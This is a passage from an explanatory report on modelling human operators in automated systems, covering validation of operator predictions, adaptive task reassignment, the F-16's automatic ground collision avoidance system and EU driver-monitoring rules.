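In the autopilot study, an average response time describes only the pilots who worked out the problem, because the other nine never responded correctly. When the researchers added cues that pointed out the conflict between the pilot's input and the automation, every pilot responded appropriately. Response time therefore depends partly on the display, so a figure measured in one cockpit may not apply to another with different warnings.

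### Which failures, and for how long

The 737 MAX test suggests that engineers should test a failure by simulating its cause and letting all the effects follow. If they simulate only the effect under study, they decide in advance which cues the operator will get. In a related recommendation to the FAA (2022), an advisory committee said that manufacturers should consider multiple failures and the skills that crews can be expected to have.

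Waiting for rare failures to occur in service is impractical. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* cites a prediction that a self-driving car would need billions of miles of realistic driving to show that it is safe. Simulation can produce rare cases on demand, but it needs a model of the person, which is much harder to build than a model of the machine.

Evaluators should also report results for rare events separately, because an average can hide them. If a model's predictions of response time are wrong by 1 second in 99 events and by 30 seconds in the hundredth, the average error is only about 1.3 seconds.

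People also change as they use a system, learning how it behaves, coming to trust or distrust it, and losing skills they no longer practise. An afternoon's test cannot show these changes, so someone has to keep comparing the model with what operators do. The committee that advised the FAA recommended giving airlines the assumptions behind a safety assessment and using their feedback to check the assessment. Cardosi and colleagues suggest exploring whether anonymised records of pilot performance could serve a similar purpose.

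### Testing the decision as well as the prediction

A more accurate model can still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a machine will take over unless its model predicts that the operator will respond within 10 seconds. On four occasions the operator would take 4, 5, 6 and 14 seconds. One model predicts 7, 8, 9 and 17 seconds. It is wrong by 3 seconds every time, but the machine makes the right decision on all four occasions. Another model predicts 4, 5, 6 and 9 seconds. Its average error is 1.25 seconds, but the machine fails to take over the one time the operator needed help.

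Correct predictions about how people work now may not hold once a machine acts on them. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) found this in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* when they used their mission model to direct people's attention. The task was again to collect objects from a building before time ran out. In the earlier data, people controlling eight robots tended to send too many of them into the building and then could not get them all out.

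The researchers looked for a better schedule. For each of the eight minutes, a schedule ranked the robots' possible states, such as waiting for a destination or ready to pick up an object, and the operator was to serve the robot in the highest-ranked state first. With 24 possible rankings per minute, there were 24⁸ (about 110 billion) possible schedules, so a search program tested a changing sample of them in the model. The model predicted that the best schedule tested would raise the average score by nearly three points, with more than one extra object collected and fewer than half as many robots lost.

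Twelve new people then tried three versions of the interface. In manual mode they chose which robot to help. In guided mode the software highlighted the robots the schedule favoured, but people could choose any of them. In auto mode they pressed "Next" and the software chose.

The first predictions were wrong partly because a computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time for a map search from 20 seconds to 15. After the researchers corrected for this, the model still predicted too many collected objects and less than half the actual number of lost robots. In auto mode, people spent an average of 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than people in the original study had. Because they had not chosen the robot themselves, they sometimes needed extra time to understand its situation. The model was based on the assumption that these times would stay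 the same under a new schedule.

Once the researchers entered the longer times, the model's predictions matched the results well. That supports its account of how delays affect a mission, but the researchers could correct the times only after watching people use the schedule.

Average scores were lowest in auto mode, but the differences between the three modes were small enough to be due to chance. People reported less workload in auto mode, yet eight of the twelve liked it least, and many were frustrated that they could not choose a robot. Eight preferred guided mode, where their choices matched the schedule about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% in manual mode, where they could not see it. Several said the highlighting drew their attention to a robot they might have missed.

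Crandall and colleagues conclude that predictions should guide operators rather than dictate to them. Any such model will sometimes be wrong, and an operator who can ignore it has a chance to compensate. The experiment supports this mainly by showing how easily a model can go wrong and how much people disliked being overruled. It does not show that guidance improved the score, and with twelve participants it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

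### Checking the model while it works

A run-time model can also test itself by comparing each prediction with what the operator does next. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small drone flying near a person on foot. They used the noisy-rationality model, but they interpreted β as a measure of how well the model describes the person at the moment. The machine considers several values of β and updates its belief in each one after every action:

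new belief in β ∝ P(observed action | β) × old belief in β

It then averages the predictions for the different values of β, weighting each by its current probability. If the person walks as expected, high values gain weight and the drone can pass fairly close. If the person steps around something the drone's software does not represent, low values gain weight, the predicted positions spread out, and the drone keeps further away.

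The example of the drone operator and two targets shows the effect. The machine estimates that the operator is heading for A and considers two possible values of β. With β = 3, its model assigns a 95% probability to a turn toward A, and with β = 0, it assigns 50% to each target.

| Turns observed so far | Belief that β is 3 | Predicted chance that the next turn is toward A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
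| One toward B | 46% | 71% |
| Two toward B | 7% | 53% |
| Eight toward A, then two toward B | 93% | 92% |

With β fixed at 3, the machine would keep predicting a turn toward A with 95% confidence, but with the check, two surprises make it almost completely uncertain. The check does not show why the operator turned, so a low β is a reason for the machine to rely less on its model, not evidence that the operator is incompetent.

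The last row shows that after eight ordinary turns, the machine is so confident in its model that two surprises barely affect the prediction. Designers can reduce this weakness by giving older observations less weight, but then a few ordinary slips will also make the machine uncertain.

Other systems, described in 2025 and 2026, respond to surprises by looking for a new goal, as Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot does, or by returning control to the user.

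MCAS had no check of this kind. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the crew opposed it more than 20 times. This was strong evidence that its commands seriously conflicted with what the pilots wanted the aircraft to do, but MCAS was not designed to use that evidence.

### Why ordinary behaviour says little about emergencies

A model may predict an operator well for thousands of hours without encountering the situation where its predictions matter most. Those hours show how the person behaves when the displays agree and the procedures are familiar. In an emergency, the person is under stress, has had little chance to practise and may face several alerts at once. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental capacity and narrow their attention, so they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. A run-time check can detect that the model's predictions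 have failed only after the operator has done something unexpected, when there may be little time left.

Simulated emergencies are better evidence, but participants know they are in a test and that nobody will die. Cardosi and colleagues recommend treating simulator performance as a best case. In 2024 they found no valid method for reliably predicting how pilots will behave in actual operations.

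Under the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer that cannot validate a critical assumption should add a safety margin or show that its conclusion does not depend on the assumption. For the 737 MAX, engineers could have calculated what would happen if a crew took a minute to recognise the problem, or never did. If the aircraft could not survive that, its safety depended on a prediction about pilots that nobody had tested under realistic conditions.

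## Reassigning tasks when the operator is overloaded

Adaptive automation takes over some of an operator's work when it estimates that they are overloaded, and returns it when they can manage it again. Researchers have written about this idea much more than they have tested it. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) is a US Army review based on a full reading of 133 aviation articles from the previous decade. Only 13 had put adaptive automation to use, and most of the others were literature reviews or design proposals.

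### How the loop works

Adaptive automation is a control loop that, like a thermostat, acts when a reading crosses a threshold. Designers have to choose what to measure, where to set the threshold, which task to take over, how to tell the operator, and when to give the task back.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version with 24 Army pilots. The pilots did four tasks at once on a computer: they switched off warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a drifting circle on a target and balanced fuel between tanks. The software could do any of the four. When the estimated workload rose above a red line, it picked the task whose removal should help most. When the workload fell below a lower green line, it picked a task to give back. In some sessions it made these changes itself, and in others it suggested them by colouring a switch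 and left the decision to the pilot.

The software estimated workload from the tasks in progress and took no account of the pilot's condition, because the team considered it technically infeasible at present to turn noisy body signals into usable decisions. The team scored all 192 combinations of task states with IMPRINT, the task-modelling program that Andrews applied to fighter pilots. The software also had the script of each session, which a real aircraft would not have, so it could project the workload five seconds ahead. The experiment therefore tests ways of handing over work, but not ways of detecting overload.

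The best threshold for handing over a task depends on how well the machine does it. Vogl and colleagues set their automation to score about 80% on most tasks, roughly as well as a novice or slightly better, so that handing over everything would not always be best. With weaker automation, it would make sense to wait until the operator was under more strain.

### Choosing a trigger

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists five kinds of trigger for reassigning tasks: critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, a model of the operator, and combinations of these.

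An event trigger might activate all of an aircraft's defences whenever the pilot begins a certain kind of attack. Such a trigger is predictable, but designers have to foresee every event that matters, and the help arrives whether or not the pilot needs it. A model that predicts when operators in general will struggle also ignores whether this particular pilot needs help. A machine that measures the pilot's performance or physiology can respond to the individual.

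Performance triggers need enough data to be reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues counted how many of four changes on a map each person noticed, and turned on the help if the person noticed fewer than half. Someone who normally notices 60% of changes will notice fewer than two out of four about 18% of the time, and will get help they do not need. Someone who normally notices only 30% will notice at least two about 35% of the time, and will get no help. More observations would reduce both errors, but the help would come later, after more mistakes.

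A system that monitors physiological signals can reassign tasks before the operator makes a mistake, although estimates from these signals are often inaccurate for new people and new tasks. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, used brain signals to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic. Air-Guardian, developed at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, tracks a pilot's eyes and helps when their attention wavers. The system reduced flight risk and improved navigation in tests, according to a *Forbes* column by Tanya Eves quoted in MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond* (2026). These results would support the system as a whole. To show that the eye tracking itself was useful, a test would have to find that pilots do worse when they get the same help at other times. Attention can also waver from boredom,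 which taking work away would not relieve.

Designers can limit the harm from wrong estimates. For software that helps plan drone routes, Afergan (2014) proposed acting only when the system is highly confident in its estimate of the user, and changing only the parts of the display that the user has no reason to monitor. A false alarm then does little damage, but the system also can't provide the most useful help, which is taking over a task the operator would otherwise have to watch.

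Another option is to require two signals to agree. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, mentions systems that act only if performance drops and a workload measure is high. Suppose that each signal catches 80% of overloaded minutes and wrongly flags 20% of the others, and that their errors are independent. Requiring both catches 64% of overloaded minutes and wrongly flags 4% of the others. If the operator is overloaded 5% of the time, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 17% to 46%, but the share of overloaded minutes that the machine misses also rises, from 20% to 36%.

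### Why the help can switch on and off

Even with perfect measurement, the loop can be unstable, because the machine's help lowers the workload it is measuring. Suppose an operator's tasks add up to a workload of 80 out of 100, and the machine takes over a task worth 25 whenever the workload is above 70. It measures 80 and takes the task. The next reading is 55, so it gives the task back, and the workload returns to 80. This cycle continues for as long as the operator has that much to do.

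The usual remedy is to use two thresholds, an approach engineers call hysteresis. The machine takes a task when the operator's workload rises above the upper threshold and returns it only when the workload falls below the lower one. In the table, the machine measures workload once a minute, and any change applies from the next minute.

| Minute | Workload of all tasks | Reading and action with one threshold (70) | Reading and action with two thresholds (70 and 40) |
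|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60, no change | 60, no change |
| 2 | 80 | 80, takes the task | 80, takes the task |
| 3 | 80 | 55, returns it | 55, keeps it |
| 4 | 80 | 80, takes it again | 55, keeps it |
| 5 | 80 | 55, returns it | 55, keeps it |
| 6 | 60 | 60, no change | 35, returns it |

The thresholds have to be far enough apart:

upper threshold − lower threshold ≥ workload that the help removes

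The machine returns a task when the reading falls below the lower threshold. The operator's workload then rises by the amount the help had removed, and it must not pass the upper threshold again. In the example, the lower threshold can therefore be at most 70 − 25 = 45. If it were 50, a total workload of 72 would cause the same cycle as before, because the reading with help would be 47, which is low enough for the machine to return the task.

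Taking a task back is also work, because the operator has to find out what has happened to it. If this adds 10 to the workload for a few minutes, the gap between the thresholds has to be at least 35, so the lower threshold can be at most 35. With the table's lower threshold of 40, the machine would return the task at a reading of 39. The task would bring the workload to 64, catching up on it would raise that to 74, and the machine would take the task again.

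A wide gap can keep the operator off a task for longer than necessary. With a lower threshold of 35, they get the task back only when the total workload falls below 60, although they could have managed anything up to 60 plus the 10 for catching up. Until then, they are out of practice and less aware of the task, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

Readings also fluctuate by chance, so designers often add minimum durations. The machine might wait until the reading has stayed high for 30 seconds before it acts, then keep the new arrangement for at least five minutes, which limits it to 12 changes an hour. But minimum durations do not fix thresholds that are too close together. With a single threshold of 70 and a steady workload of 80 that drops below 70 with help, the operator would get five minutes of help followed by five minutes of overload. It would be safer to apply the five-minute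 minimum only to periods of help, so that the machine can resume helping quickly.

The machine can also correct for its own help. If the help lowers the operator's workload by 25, the machine can add 25 to a reading of 55 to get 80, which means the whole job would still be too much. Miller and Dorneich recommend a model of the task partly for this reason. The correction works only if the help removes as much work as the designers think. If the operator distrusts the automation and keeps checking it, the help removes less, and adding 25 overstates the workload of the whole job.

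### Does the timing matter?

Help timed to the operator's condition is harder to build than help that is always on, so it should work better to justify the extra effort. Testing this requires comparing it with the same help given at other times.

*Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles* (Russell, 2005) reports the first complete loop of this kind in a realistic military task. Software estimated the condition of people operating combat drones and helped them accordingly, which increased mission effectiveness by 67%. This shows that the full loop, from measurement to assistance, can work, but the gain may have come from the help itself, regardless of when it was given.

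In another experiment with a simulated drone task, a neural network used body signals to detect high and low workload in real time. Operators did better when help followed these signals than when they got no help or got it at random. They improved more when the researchers set the level of difficulty that triggered the help separately for each operator than when they used the group's average.

Random help is a fairly good comparison, but it may switch more or less often than adaptive help. A yoked design removes that difference by giving each person in a comparison group the same sequence of changes as someone in the adaptive group. Both people get the same help and interruptions, but the timing is matched to only one of them. An experiment with 36 people applied this design to a tracking task that switched according to brain signals, and its results also favoured adaptive help.

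The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues appears to show a large benefit from timing, but its design makes that hard to establish. Sixteen people each ran twelve five-minute reconnaissance missions with a drone and a ground vehicle. They identified targets in the drone's images, rerouted the ground vehicle, answered radio calls and watched a map for icons that moved. They had no help in some missions, while in others software took over target identification halfway through, either for everyone or only for people who had noticed fewer than half of these movements so far.

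People noticed 22.6% of the map changes with no help, 42.9% when everyone got help and 57.8% when help depended on their score. Their average workload ratings, out of 100, were 42.5, 32.5 and 23.8 respectively. They also answered more questions about the situation correctly with help than without, but the difference between the two kinds of help could be due to chance.

Going from 42.9% to 57.8% is a relative gain of about 35%, although the paper gives 54% in one place. Better timing does not easily explain the gain, because the adaptive help came on in 60 of the 64 missions where it was available, at the same point and in the same form as the help that everyone got. The other four missions could have raised the average by at most 6 percentage points, even if those people had noticed every change in them and none in the matching missions with help for everyone. The observed difference was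 15 points, and the rest may be due to chance or to people behaving differently for some other reason.

Parasuraman and colleagues also found that the help brought weaker performers up to the level of those who had not needed it. Some of this would have happened without the help, because luck affects scores on just four map changes, and both high and low scorers tend to move toward the average on the next four. The experiment also did not test handing tasks back to the operator, since the help stayed on until the mission ended.

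Johnson pooled 35 experiments from 2000 to 2025. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, with positive numbers for improvements.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust in the automation | 0.40 | wider than for the other outcomes |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

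An effect of 0.50 means that about 69% of people with adaptive automation would report less workload than the average person without it. Johnson also found that triggers based on the operator's state worked best and triggers based on performance worked worst. Performance triggers may have done worst partly because some operators worried about the machine taking over when they made a mistake.

These figures are approximate, and Johnson does not list the 35 studies or say how much their results varied. The comparison groups include people with no automation, so the averages combine the benefit of having help with the benefit of timing it well. In some of the pooled studies, the operator switched the help on. The results therefore support flexible automation in general, but they cannot show whether the machine or the operator should control it.

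Only two of the studies tested how well people did the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference from people who had used fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline. These experiments were much too short to test Bainbridge's concern about lost skill, which would take months or years of use.

### Who should decide

Adaptable automation leaves task reassignment to the operator, so the machine doesn't have to estimate the operator's condition. The operator also knows which tasks the machine is doing because they assigned them.

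Miller and Dorneich favor giving operators this kind of control. Based on years of work on associate systems and Augmented Cognition, they advise designers to "beware relying too heavily on inferred operator state or intent". They argue that in complex and dangerous work, automation is very rarely trustworthy enough to justify removing the person from control. Operators resent losing control, and pilots often would not use an associate in realistic conditions unless they could at least override it. Miller and Dorneich also think developers may be tempted to show off what their systems can do where less automation would work better.

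They accept that an operator cannot save effort without giving up some control. But the operator could give up control over the details of a task and still decide who does it.

The main objection is that an overloaded person may be unable to ask for help. They have to notice that they are overloaded, choose a task and hand it over, and Vogl, D'Alessandro and their co-authors point out that this gives pilots more work when they are already overtaxed. The extra work may be small. If handing over a task takes 5 seconds and frees 20 seconds in every minute, the operator regains the lost time after 15 seconds. But they have to find those 5 seconds at the busiest moment, and a burst of work that lasts only 10 seconds will end before they have regained them. Noticing the overload may be harder still, since someone absorbed in one task can miss the signs that they are neglecting the others.

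An experiment on controlling several drones compared three groups. One group switched on partial automation and cues about priorities themselves, another had this help switched on by their body signals, and the third worked without it. In the first session, the group that switched the help on themselves did slightly better than the other two. By the third session, the group whose body signals controlled the help did best. People apparently had to learn to work with help they didn't control, so a short trial could lead a designer to reject a system that would eventually work better.

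Stress may change how operator control compares with automatic help. Johnson describes experiments by Sauer and others in which operators under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident when they controlled the automation themselves. Automatic help triggered by poor performance sometimes increased their sense of workload, fatigue and anxiety.

The Army experiment compared suggestions with forced changes, which pilots could not refuse or reverse. Each pilot did four ten-minute sessions, using each method once with an extra panel and once without it. The panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds and gave the pilot some influence over the software's decisions. Vogl and colleagues froze the simulation from time to time to ask the pilots what was happening. The table gives average scores. The maximum is 1 for comprehension and projection, and a higher multitasking score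 means that the pilot managed the four tasks together more efficiently.

| Condition | Comprehension | Projection | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate hidden, changes forced | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Estimate hidden, changes suggested | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Estimate visible, changes forced | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Estimate visible, changes suggested | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

Pilots understood the situation better when they made the automation decisions themselves, whichever display they used. One comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated recently, and people are more likely to remember a change they made themselves. The benefit may therefore be mostly in knowing who was doing what, though that still matters in a handover.

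Pilots reported about the same workload whether or not they had the choice, between 60 and 62 out of 100 in every condition. This weakens the objection that asking operators to decide will burden them. But with the choice, pilots scored lower on questions about what was currently on the screen, falling from 0.62 to 0.51 when the estimate was hidden and from 0.66 to 0.60 when it was visible.

The pilots also spent less time watching the automated fuel task when they had chosen to automate it than when the machine had. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as trust, although the pilots' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the two methods. The automation also freed more of the pilots' attention when they chose it, so it may provide less relief when the machine imposes it.

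The experiment never tested the pilots without automation, so it cannot show whether either method helped them. It also used only simple tasks, with nothing at stake.

### Sharing the decision

Operators can give their consent in advance. In most associate programs, pilots specified what the machine was allowed to do, usually on the ground before the mission. This let them decide calmly, and the machine could then act during the flight without interrupting them. But nobody can foresee every situation, and Miller and Dorneich found that people often changed their minds about how they wanted to work with an associate after using one even briefly. It would therefore be better if pilots set these permissions after some practice in a simulator and could change them in flight.

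The machine can also propose each change, but it then needs a rule for when the operator does not answer. It can either wait for approval, as in the Army experiment, or go ahead unless the operator says no.

The choice matters because overloaded people are the most likely to miss a proposal. Suppose a machine makes 100 proposals and, as with the workload monitor described earlier, the operator is really overloaded for only 32 of them. Suppose also that an overloaded operator misses half of the proposals and accepts the rest, while an operator with a normal workload notices and refuses 90% of them.

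| Rule | Times an overloaded operator gets help, out of 32 | Unneeded changes, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| The machine acts without asking | 32 | 68 |
| The machine acts unless the operator refuses | 32 | 7 |
| The machine acts only if the operator accepts | 16 | 0 |

With these numbers, letting operators refuse prevents most of the mistakes and keeps all of the useful help. This assumes that overloaded operators want whatever help the machine offers. If the machine picks the wrong task, such as the one the operator is concentrating on, the operator may be too busy to stop it. A sensible design could take over tasks that are easy to give back unless the operator refuses, and wait for approval before taking any others. Both ways of asking also interrupt the operator 68 times unnecessarily, so the machine still needs an accurate trigger.

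Operators may also find suggestions more acceptable than automatic decisions, as most participants did in Crandall and colleagues' experiment with eight robots.

Miller and Dorneich want interfaces designed for the times when the machine is wrong. They suggest telling the operator about a change before and after it happens, and providing a quick way back to the previous display. An off switch is a cruder solution because it also removes the useful help. If the operator can quickly undo a change, a wrong estimate does less harm, so the machine can act on less certain evidence.

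An operator who can see the machine's estimate can dispute it. Johnson recommends that the machine show who is in control and give a short reason for each change. He cites a study in which a simple display of this kind helped people use a decision aid correctly. But Vogl and colleagues conclude that a permanent display of the estimate increased workload and made pilots worse at multitasking and at predicting what would happen next. They recommend hiding it during demanding work and showing it in training or on request.

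The experiment's average scores do not support much of this. In the results table, pilots scored higher on multitasking and projection when the estimate was visible. Only comprehension was better when it was hidden, and the difference was small when pilots made the decisions themselves. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence for hiding the estimate. It also tested a whole panel of information, which would take much more attention than a brief reason given at the moment of a change.

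Miller and Dorneich suggest that the machine could learn from the changes each operator accepts and rejects, which would adapt it to the individual without extra questions. But if the machine goes ahead whenever the operator doesn't refuse, it will record an operator who was too busy to answer as having approved.

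## Taking control when the operator does not respond

An operator who does not respond may be busy, asleep or unconscious, or may see no need to do anything. When an accident is seconds away, a machine has to act without knowing which. This uncertainty matters less if the machine can assess the danger without having to work out the operator's state.

### A fighter that pulls up by itself

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious after a hard turn. Such crashes caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. The US Air Force tried six warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Many warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. Warnings are also useless to an unconscious pilot. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design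 with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts the incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds.

In September 2014 the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The pilot loads a digital map of the terrain before take-off. In flight, the software constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover at that moment, and compares it with the highest ground ahead. If the two are about to meet, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

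Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list three design principles in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid the collision.

The purpose of the system therefore comes last, for reasons given in the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source versions. If the software cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, it does nothing, because a recovery based on a false reading could itself fly the aircraft into the ground. (MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software, had no such rule and kept acting on one faulty sensor.) The second principle outranks the third because pilots will turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, and it cannot prevent crashes once it is off.

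### One number in place of a pilot monitor

To find out when a recovery would count as an interruption, the designers had test pilots fly toward the ground at many dive and bank angles and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. They did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The system acts when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too late for a pilot to recover unaided but soon enough for a computer.

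Earlier systems used height, which is a poor guide to danger. At 300 metres, an aircraft descending at 50 metres per second has six seconds before it hits the ground, while one descending at 200 metres per second has 1.5. Lyons and colleagues also give the pilots' limit as a time, but they count back from the last moment when the aircraft's hardest pull-up would still clear the ground.

The limit is a model of the operator, set at design time, that assumes only that a capable pilot will already have pulled up. Suppose capable pilots pull up an average of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, with a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds. If their timing follows a bell curve, a system that took over 1.2 seconds before that moment would interrupt about one of their dives in nine, compared with about one in 400 if it waited until 0.8 seconds.

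In those few cases, there is still little disagreement about what to do. A pilot on a strafing run means to dive and a pilot who has blacked out has no intention at all, but both need to pull up now. The software needs only the assumption that the pilot does not want to hit the ground, so it does not have to infer a goal. That assumption is a normative one, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

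The manoeuvre is also the one a trained pilot would choose. Altunkaya and Özkol note a consensus that a takeover is acceptable if it is "timely and aggressive". A gentler recovery would have to start earlier, when a capable pilot might still be planning to pull up harder. Pilots can also add to the recovery. The first pilot the system saved was conscious and pulled 7 g, so the aircraft levelled out higher than it would have under automatic control.

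### What the pilots made of it

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft as of a save in July 2020. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s had no crashes of this type in more than eight years after installation. This is strong evidence, given that six warning systems had made no measurable difference.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust in the system depended most on the absence of false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests, its familiar manoeuvre, and the two arrows on the head-up display that move together as a takeover approaches. Other pilots may trust the system less.

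Too little trust in Auto GCAS is a problem because pilots can switch it off, but too much trust could also be dangerous. Pilots who believe that the system will always save them might fly more aggressively, or use the arrows to judge how much lower they can go. That would weaken the assumption behind the design, because the 1.5-second figure describes pilots relying on their own judgment. The system's designers also aimed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record, not all of them.

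### Light aircraft and the problem of landing

The FAA has funded research into a version for small private aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that installing it in every such aircraft could save as many as 110 lives a year in the United States. Light aircraft climb poorly but can turn quickly at low speed, so the software considers three escapes (a climb straight ahead, to the left or to the right). It acts only when the last available escape is about to become impossible. In simulations of a Cessna 172 under more than 60,000 sets of conditions, it protected the aircraft in 98.5% of cases.

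The software did much worse on the second principle. Hook and colleagues replayed 8,241 recorded Cessna flight segments, 3,377 hours in all, through it. It would have taken over at least once in 34% of them, and about twice per flight hour on average. Most of these activations were near runways, often while pilots were practising landings. A competent pilot flies toward the ground on purpose when landing, so being close to it at that point doesn't suggest that anything is wrong.

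The researchers tried suppressing activations over mapped runways. In one month of data, this raised the share of segments with no activation from 40% to 66%. Many of the remaining activations happened just outside the mapped area.

The replay probably overstates the problem. Some activations were warranted, and others came from faulty position or altitude data. The recordings also lacked the aircraft's bank angle, so the team calculated it without accounting for the wind.

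Live trials went better than the replay. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) report in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* that there were few unneeded activations in 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, including low flying and work around airports. The rate in the replay would have produced about 120 activations of all kinds in that time. But the trials were small and exposed critical deficiencies in the software. LeClair and colleagues say that a civil version must let the pilot disconnect it and take manual control immediately, since a rare wrong activation could create a danger where there was none.

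### Watching the driver

Automatic emergency braking in cars resembles Auto GCAS in that it responds to an obstacle and not to the driver's state of mind. Driver monitoring is meant to work earlier, while the road ahead may still be clear, so it has to assess the driver.

*Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these systems for Britain's vehicle standards agency. The first systems inferred drowsiness from how the person drove. Volvo's 2007 system watched the car's position in its lane, and Mercedes-Benz's 2009 system analysed steering along with more than 70 other factors. This method fails when the car steers itself, because there is no human steering to analyse. Some cars checked for hands on the wheel, and drivers fooled them by attaching weights to it. Manufacturers have since moved to infrared cameras that track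 the driver's head, eyelids and gaze.

Since July 2024 the European Union has required all new vehicles to have a drowsiness warning, which must activate by the time the driver reaches level 8 on a nine-point scale ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake"). A distraction warning became compulsory for new models on the same date, and for all new vehicles from July 2026. It activates when the driver looks down, for example at a phone.

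| Speed | Longest look down before a warning | Distance travelled in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h or more | 6 seconds | 33 metres at 20 km/h |
| 50 km/h or more | 3.5 seconds | 49 metres at 50 km/h, 126 metres at 130 km/h |

The rules allow another 1.5 seconds in some conditions. Like the fighter's threshold, these limits are fixed and apply to everyone, but exceeding one is much weaker evidence of danger. Most drivers who look down for 3.5 seconds do not crash, and some crash after a shorter glance.

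### From a warning to a stop

The distraction warning combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration and continues until the driver looks up. Cars that do more of the driving can do more than warn the driver. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot takes over in slow motorway traffic and lets the driver shop online or deal with email. It locks the driver out of this feature if the camera cannot detect their head and both eyes.

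When such a system needs the driver to take back control, it issues a "transition demand" and gives the driver a set time, such as ten seconds, to do so. Drive Pilot tightens the seat belt if the driver does not respond to the first request. If a driver is unresponsive, perhaps after a heart attack, a car with automatic braking and lane keeping may be able to stop safely in its lane.

Locking a driver out of the automation before it starts is fairly safe. Withdrawing it while the car is moving would give control to someone the monitor has just classified as unfit to drive, so the automation has to keep control until the driver responds or the car stops.

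Some evidence suggests that escalation works. In a simulator study for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, drowsy drivers left their lane less often with staged alerts than with single ones. The effect on real crashes could be smaller. The maker of Guardian, a system for vehicle fleets, claims 93% fewer fatigue-related events and 68% less distracted driving, but Deans and colleagues point out that the company does not specify how it arrived at these figures. Guardian also sends its recordings to human analysts, who alert the fleet's managers, so any reduction would not be due to the camera alone.

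Nobody has published accuracy figures from a standard test, so buyers cannot compare the products on sale. Camera systems in research papers detected drowsiness with an accuracy of 72% to nearly 100%, but mostly in laboratories, and many of the datasets used staged behaviour such as pretend yawns. The EU's drowsiness rule lets manufacturers validate a system on as few as ten people. If a system fails for one driver in twenty, a random group of ten has a 60% chance of including none of them:

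0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Such failures are likely to affect particular groups. Cameras can have trouble with sunglasses, facial hair, skin colour, narrow eyes and unusual posture. According to its specifications, one add-on device does not work for people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows.

Tracking a driver's gaze perfectly is not enough to measure attention, because the driver may be daydreaming or may look at a hazard without noticing it. The EU rule covers only visual distraction because the technology for detecting mental distraction is immature. The National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) reports that NHTSA plans to test a prototype that combines several sources of data, to learn how well it works and whether drivers accept it.

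Drivers' acceptance of the distraction warning matters because they can turn it off, although it comes back on the next time they start the car. If false warnings lead them to turn it off on every journey, the system will fail in the same way as the F-16's early warnings did.

### Airliners with one pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed reducing the crew on long flights to two pilots. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but during the cruise one would fly while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

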